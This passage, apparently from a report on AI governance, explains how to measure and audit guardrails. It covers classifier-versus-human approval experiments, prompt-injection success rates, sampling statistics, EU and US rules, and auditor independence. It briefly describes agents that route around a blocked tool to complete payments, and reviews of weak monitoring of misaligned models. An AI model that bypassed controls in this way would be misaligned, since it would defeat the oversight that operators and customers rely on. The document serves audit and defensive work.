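A control can also fail because nobody finished building it. The design documents for EPAM's prototype listed three monitoring tools, but Grynets and colleagues found that the team had connected none of them. The software prepared records of its activity but did not send them anywhere. A manager who relied on those documents to answer a survey would have wrongly reported that the system was monitored.

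Survey wording can reduce this problem. A firm with a list of banned words can answer yes to "Do you use guardrails?" The firm would find it harder to answer from a policy document if the survey asked how many actions the guardrail blocked last month and how many of those blocks someone reviewed. The answers would still depend on who in the firm replied, and even accurate answers would not show how much harm the guardrail had prevented.

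### Comparing use with and without a guardrail

To measure a guardrail's effect, a company has to compare similar cases with and without it. Anthropic did this for the decision to approve a command. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only 6 of the commands that the classifier missed, so adding human review would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

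This is strong evidence that the classifier detects dangerous commands more reliably than people clicking through requests. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an engineer with a live database. They also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so an employee who sees only a few requests a day might do better.

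Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A language model found that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is much weaker, because users choose the mode themselves. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a user at Gusto who leaves auto mode for the most sensitive work and checks each action by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even when the classifier has no effect.

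The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. In an invented example, each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares of flagged sessions that involve serious harm are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes.

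Comparing a system before and after a rollout avoids the problem of users choosing their own group, but other things may change in the meantime. *FIRE* (2026) reports a staged rollout of engineering safeguards, not language-model filters, for software experiments connected to live systems. It compares failures before, during and after the rollout, but explicitly does not treat the result as a causal estimate. Similarly, if a guardrail were introduced in the same month as a better language model, this kind of comparison could not separate their effects.

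The choice of language model can affect how often attacks succeed more than the guardrail does. Anthropic commissioned a test of 72 attacks using hidden instructions, each run ten times. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average when the latest models ran without it, so auto mode could have prevented very few attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate was 19% with full access and 5.8% with an automatic reviewer. Results with protection switched on therefore don't show how much the guardrail contributed.

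Simulations can run the same tasks with and without a guardrail. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own product in 6,400 simulated agent runs, divided equally between having no guardrail and using each of three versions of the product. The rate of unsafe actions fell from 10.6% without a guardrail to 7.1% with the fullest version, and agents completed about as many tasks. With a simpler version that checked only the agent's text, the rate was 8.1%. The differences among the three versions were small enough to be due to chance, so a buyer would have little reason to pay more for the fullest one. The simulation cannot show how customers or employees would react when the guardrail blocks an action.

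A randomised rollout could measure a guardrail's effects. An airline might run a guardrail on every conversation with its refund assistant but enforce its decisions for only a random half of customers. For the other half, the guardrail would just record what it would have blocked. The airline should randomise by customer rather than by message, because someone whose message is blocked may rephrase it and try again. Reviewers would then count wrong refund promises in a random sample of conversations from both groups, without knowing which group each came from. The airline would also compare how many customers in each group gave up or had to call an employee.

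Uber's new policies go through shadow mode and then a limited rollout, which staff use to catch problems before a policy goes live everywhere. If Uber assigned customers at random during the limited rollout, it could also measure the policy's effect.

If leaving half the customers unprotected would be unacceptable, a company can compare a new guardrail with the existing one. It can also introduce the new guardrail to departments in random order until all of them have it. The departments still waiting show what would have happened without it over the same period.

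The number of customers needed depends on how common the harm is. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm without and with the guardrail. If wrong refund promises affect 0.5% of customers and the guardrail halves that, the airline needs about 9,400 customers in each group, which a large airline could reach quickly. If the harm is a data leak that affects 1 customer in 20,000, it needs about 940,000 in each group. Few companies could run that trial, so for rare and serious harms they have to rely more on staged attacks and on close study of the incidents that do occur.

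## Auditing whether the controls work

Many companies cannot run a large trial with and without a guardrail, so they have to rely on an audit, in which someone other than the builder examines the guardrail. An auditor may have to establish that the company follows a process, such as testing the guardrail before use and keeping logs, which is different from establishing a result, such as a miss rate below 1%. A company can follow every step and still have a poor guardrail. As of December 2026, most AI laws and standards mainly cover process.

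### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. A model that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while an airline's refund assistant probably would not.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) that the amendments took effect on 27 July. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

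The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), assigns duties to providers and deployers. The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance and declare its accuracy in the instructions. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

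The Act requires that accuracy be "appropriate" and the remaining risk acceptable, but it sets no figures. The provider therefore proposes a threshold, and an authority can argue that it is too lenient for the system's purpose. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the provider assesses its own compliance without an outside body, but authorities can demand the documentation and logs later.

Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to follow transparency rules, including rules on informing users, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). These rules would normally cover a refund assistant that talks to customers. On 2 December 2026, bans took effect on certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

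These bans come closest to requiring a guardrail to achieve a result. If a system could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, its provider needs adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" it. The European Union's explanatory text lists runtime guardrails and content filters as possible safeguards. Safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, but the text does not specify how much reduction is sufficient.

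### Bank guidance and voluntary standards

In April 2026, US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get a model changed. It also recommends comparing a model's outputs with what later happens.

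The guidance has no enforceable standards, although a bank can still face action for breaking the law or for unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It would therefore not cover the language model or a simple rule engine in a bank's customer assistant, but it might cover a conventional classifier that scores incoming messages.

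Regulators have started to fill this gap. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the agency that supervises national banks, announced that the agency plans to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. A separate framework from the OCC (2026) guides examiners in evaluating banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence", including in customer service and lending. It covers testing, auditability, vendors and independent challenge. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners in September.

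NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary and has four parts: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations measure performance under conditions similar to actual use and involve assessors who did not build the system. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. NIST's generative AI profile of 2024 covers additional risks, such as false statements, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from narrow or anecdotal tests.

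ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, describes a management system for AI. To be certified, a company must show an outside body that it assesses risks, applies controls, audits itself and corrects problems. Certification does not establish a guardrail's miss rate.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Main process requirements | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, but duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Testing, logs, risk management, oversight | "Appropriate" accuracy and acceptable remaining risk |
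| EU AI Act, bans on intimate and child abuse material | In force | Correction of observed or reported misuse | Adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the material |
| US model-risk guidance for banks | Not enforceable; excludes generative and agentic AI | Validation, monitoring, effective challenge | No fixed figure |
| NIST framework and profile | Voluntary | Mapping, measuring and managing risks | Organisation sets its own tolerance |
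| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification available | Risk assessment, internal audit, correction | No fixed figure |

### What the airline has to assure

Amer and colleagues propose three questions for anyone who offers or requires a guardrail: what exactly does it assure, what might be lost because of the restriction, and who can question and repair it? An auditor could use them to examine an airline's refund guardrail.

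Some policies are impossible for any guard to enforce exactly, so a promise that the assistant will "never give wrong refund advice" is a poor starting point. Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, the pattern of use it applies to and the kind of attacker it assumes. The airline might claim that, in ordinary refund conversations in English, fewer than 8% of wrong refund promises reach the customer and the guardrail blocks fewer than 3% of permitted answers. It would need a separate claim about deliberate attacks.

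The auditor holds the written refund policy constant and records the version of every part that could change the outcome, including the language model, its instructions, the guard model, the blocking threshold, the document collection and the software that acts on a flag.

Next the auditor defines the population of cases that the claim covers. Conversations in the phone app count if customers ask about refunds there, even if the vendor tested only the website. The auditor should draw cases directly from the airline's records rather than accept the vendor's selection. The records must include drafts that the guardrail blocked, because customers never saw them.

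### Measuring misses and false blocks

Suppose the auditor draws 12,000 draft answers at random. Two people who know the refund policy label each draft without seeing the guardrail's verdict, and a third settles disagreements. They find 600 wrong promises and 11,400 permitted answers. The results of this invented audit are:

| Outcome | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong promises that the guardrail did not flag | 30 of 600 | 5.0% | 3.5% to 7.0% |
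| Wrong promises that reached the customer | 42 of 600 | 7.0% | 5.2% to 9.3% |
| Permitted answers blocked | 228 of 11,400 | 2.0% | 1.8% to 2.3% |

The guardrail flagged 12 wrong promises that still reached customers because the software sent each answer before the check had finished. An auditor who tested only the guardrail's verdicts would have accepted the airline's claim, but the claim was about what reached customers, so the relevant miss rate is 7.0%. That rate is below 8%, but its interval extends above 8%, so the audit has not established the claim.

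For an assistant that can issue refunds, the auditor has to follow each case to the payment system, because an agent blocked from using one tool may try again with another. An auditor can find these bypasses by running improper refund requests through a copy of the full system and checking for completed payments.

The intervals assume that the drafts are independent, so the auditor should sample customers first and then take one draft from each.

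### What the restriction costs

The airline's false-block rate of 2% measures how often the guardrail stops a permitted answer, but not what happens to the customer afterward. The auditor can follow up with a sample of the affected customers to count how many got the right answer from an employee and how many gave up on a refund they were owed.

Amer and colleagues warn that blocking information can itself cause harm. Suppose the airline's formal rules omit a legal right to compensation for delays, and the guardrail, enforcing those rules as written, blocks any answer that mentions it. Customers who never learn of the right are unlikely to complain, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the restriction is harmless. The people labelling drafts should have access to the law as well as the airline's rules, and should record where the two conflict.

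### Who can repair it

An employee who approves every flagged refund may provide little oversight. Amer and colleagues argue that overseers need enough information, time and authority to reject an outcome, revise the policy or suspend the system. They also call for ways to contest both what a guardrail allows and what it blocks.

An auditor can test the controls directly, for instance by submitting a complaint about a false block and timing the correction. The auditor can also ask the responsible employee to demonstrate how to switch the guardrail off, and check whether past objections led to changes. Naming that employee on an organisation chart does not show that the controls work.

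### Repeating the audit after a change

A new model, threshold or refund rule can change the results, so the airline has to test again. Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes differences between them easier to detect.

Suppose that, after an update, the guardrail misses 45 of the 600 wrong promises instead of 30. It misses 21 that the old version caught and catches 6 that the old version missed. If neither version were better, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the update probably made the guardrail worse at catching wrong promises like these. The intervals for the old and new miss rates, 3.5% to 7.0% and 5.7% to 9.9%, overlap, but that does not show that the difference is noise.

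The auditor should keep some cases secret and replace them over time, so that nobody can tune the guardrail to pass them.

### When violations are rare

The refund audit was manageable because 5% of the drafts were wrong. Many serious violations are far less common, and companies often want a much lower miss rate for them. Suppose a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its guardrail misses fewer than 0.1% of violations. If the test finds no misses, the number of violating cases it needs is

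n = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 2,995

A single miss raises the requirement to about 4,740 cases.

If one conversation in 10,000 violates the policy, a random sample has to contain about 30 million conversations to include 2,995 violations, and few companies have that many. Reading them at one minute each would take about 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 years of full-time work for one person.

Auditing a rule about actions may not require as many cases. If a payment gateway blocks every refund above $500, an auditor can examine that rule and try to get around it instead of waiting for rare examples.

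### Enriched sampling

Enriched sampling means reviewing a larger share of the conversations that are likely to contain violations. For example, the auditor can use a second, more sensitive filter to pick out suspicious conversations that the guardrail let through. To estimate the total number of violations among the more suspicious conversations, and separately among the less suspicious ones, the auditor divides the number found in each group by the share of that group reviewed.

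Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a year (again, the figures are invented):

| Group | Conversations | Reviewed | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail blocked | 20,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 900 |
| Let through, second filter suspicious | 50,000 | 2,500 | 4 | 80 |
| Let through, second filter not suspicious | 9,930,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

From 13,500 reviews, the auditor estimates that there were 980 violations and that the guardrail missed 80 of them, or about 8%. That figure depends heavily on the last group of 9.93 million conversations, where the auditor reviewed 10,000 and found no violations. The 95% upper limit on that group's violation rate is about 0.03%, so it could contain almost 3,000 violations. The true miss rate could then be as high as 77%, even if the other two estimates were exactly right.

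The 8% estimate therefore assumes that the second filter finds nearly all the violations that the guardrail misses, which is doubtful if both filters learned from similar examples. To show that the last group contains fewer than 100 violations, the auditor would have to review about 297,000 of its conversations and find none. Customer complaints and security reports can suggest where to look, but the auditor cannot use them in the calculation without knowing each case's chance of being selected.

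Auditors can also write violating cases or have specialists attack the system. This can supply 2,995 violations without anyone reading 30 million conversations. The miss rate applies to real traffic only if the written cases resemble real violations in kind and difficulty. Written cases are a good way to measure performance on known kinds of violation, while random samples can reveal kinds nobody thought to write. An audit should report the two results separately.

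### When another model supplies the labels

Companies often use a language model to label cases because human labels are expensive. If the labeling model and the guardrail make the same mistakes, the audit will overstate how well the guardrail works.

Suppose the guardrail blocks 900 of 1,000 violations and misses 100. The labelling model recognises 95% of the blocked violations but only 40% of the missed ones, because they are harder to spot. It therefore counts 855 blocked violations and 40 misses, which gives a measured miss rate of about 4.5%, less than half the true rate of 10%.

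False alarms are also a problem when violations are rare. If 1,000 of 10 million conversations contain a violation, a labelling model that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones produces about ten false alarms for every real violation.

The best remedy is to have people label a random part of the sample and use the difference between their labels and the model's to correct the model's results. If the model marks 1.0% of let-through answers as violations and people mark 0.6% of the same answers, the auditor subtracts 0.4 percentage points from the model's estimate for the full sample. The auditor must also include the correction's own margin of error. People should also label some cases where the model and the guardrail agree, as Uber's reviewers do. For rare violations, the sample people label may still have to be very large.

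### Model updates that nobody announces

Vendors such as AWS update their models automatically, so an audit of a hosted filter can become outdated even if the customer changes nothing. A business should ask for fixed versions, advance notice of changes and a version number in every log entry.

The business can also run a fixed set of cases every day and look for changed verdicts. If an update changes 2% of verdicts, a random set of 300 cases has a 99.8% chance of including at least one change. If the update changes 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. A daily test is good at detecting large changes but can miss small ones that affect thousands of customers. The business also has to allow for ordinary variation between runs.

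The AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", which includes an unplanned change that affects whether the system complies. A provider that buys its guard model from another company may not know when such a change occurs. The Act requires the provider and supplier to have a written agreement on information and technical access, which the provider could use to require notice of updates. It exempts suppliers of most free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose AI models.

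### What a vendor keeps secret

A customer of a commercial guardrail often cannot see its training data, code or internal test failures. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this problem for bank models but still considers it sound practice to validate vendor products and monitor their results. A business can do much of this from outside by submitting its own cases and recording the guardrail's verdicts. It should first check that the contract permits adversarial testing.

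Outside testing cannot reveal everything the vendor knows. One solution is to let an auditor inspect confidential material and publish conclusions without disclosing the material. The evaluation group METR has done this with Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

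In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These reviews covered a developer's assessment of its own models, not a business customer's use of a guardrail. An airline would usually have less bargaining power and access. It could still ask the vendor to share a confidential list of known failures, either with the airline or with an auditor who works for several customers. The auditor should state what it requested and what the vendor refused, so readers can judge how much may be missing.

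### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to avoid reporting bad news. The AI Act does little to remove this incentive. When a provider of a high-risk biometric system uses an outside assessment body, the provider can generally choose which one, except for certain public-sector uses.

The Federal Reserve's idea of effective challenge offers a partial remedy inside a company. Reviewers should have enough standing to get a model changed, and the company should look for conflicts of interest between the people who build models and those who validate them. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the assistant would have such a conflict, whatever their department.

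It would be better for a regulator or a group of customers to choose outside auditors and pay them from a common fund, because the audited company would then have less influence over who gets the next contract. If that is impossible, the auditor can publish the test plan and pass marks before seeing any results, choose the test cases independently and report every test, including failed ones. These steps make it harder to hide a poor result, but the company can still decide not to rehire the auditor.

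An independent audit also needs a good design. Auditors with no conflict of interest can reach different conclusions about the same hiring model if one tests its ratings and another tests its rankings. A second auditor should be able to repeat the audit from the recorded cases, labels and versions.

### What a log can establish

Logs are essential to an audit, but they mostly record that something happened. An entry might show that a refund answer passed a grounding check with a score of 0.82, but not whether the retrieved policy was current or the answer was right. A reviewer has to establish that by comparing the answer with the policy that applied on that date, then checking what the customer was paid.

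A log of human approvals does not show whether reviewers catch violations. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the obviously dangerous commands, and a company could present a log of those approvals as complete oversight. An auditor can measure how well reviewers work by placing known violations that the system cannot carry out in the queue and counting how many the reviewers refuse.

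Logs can also expire before anyone needs them. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, and the tribunal ruled in 2024. A log kept only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have expired before the ruling. Subject to privacy law, a company should keep its logs, and the policy and model versions needed to interpret them, for at least as long as a customer can bring a claim.
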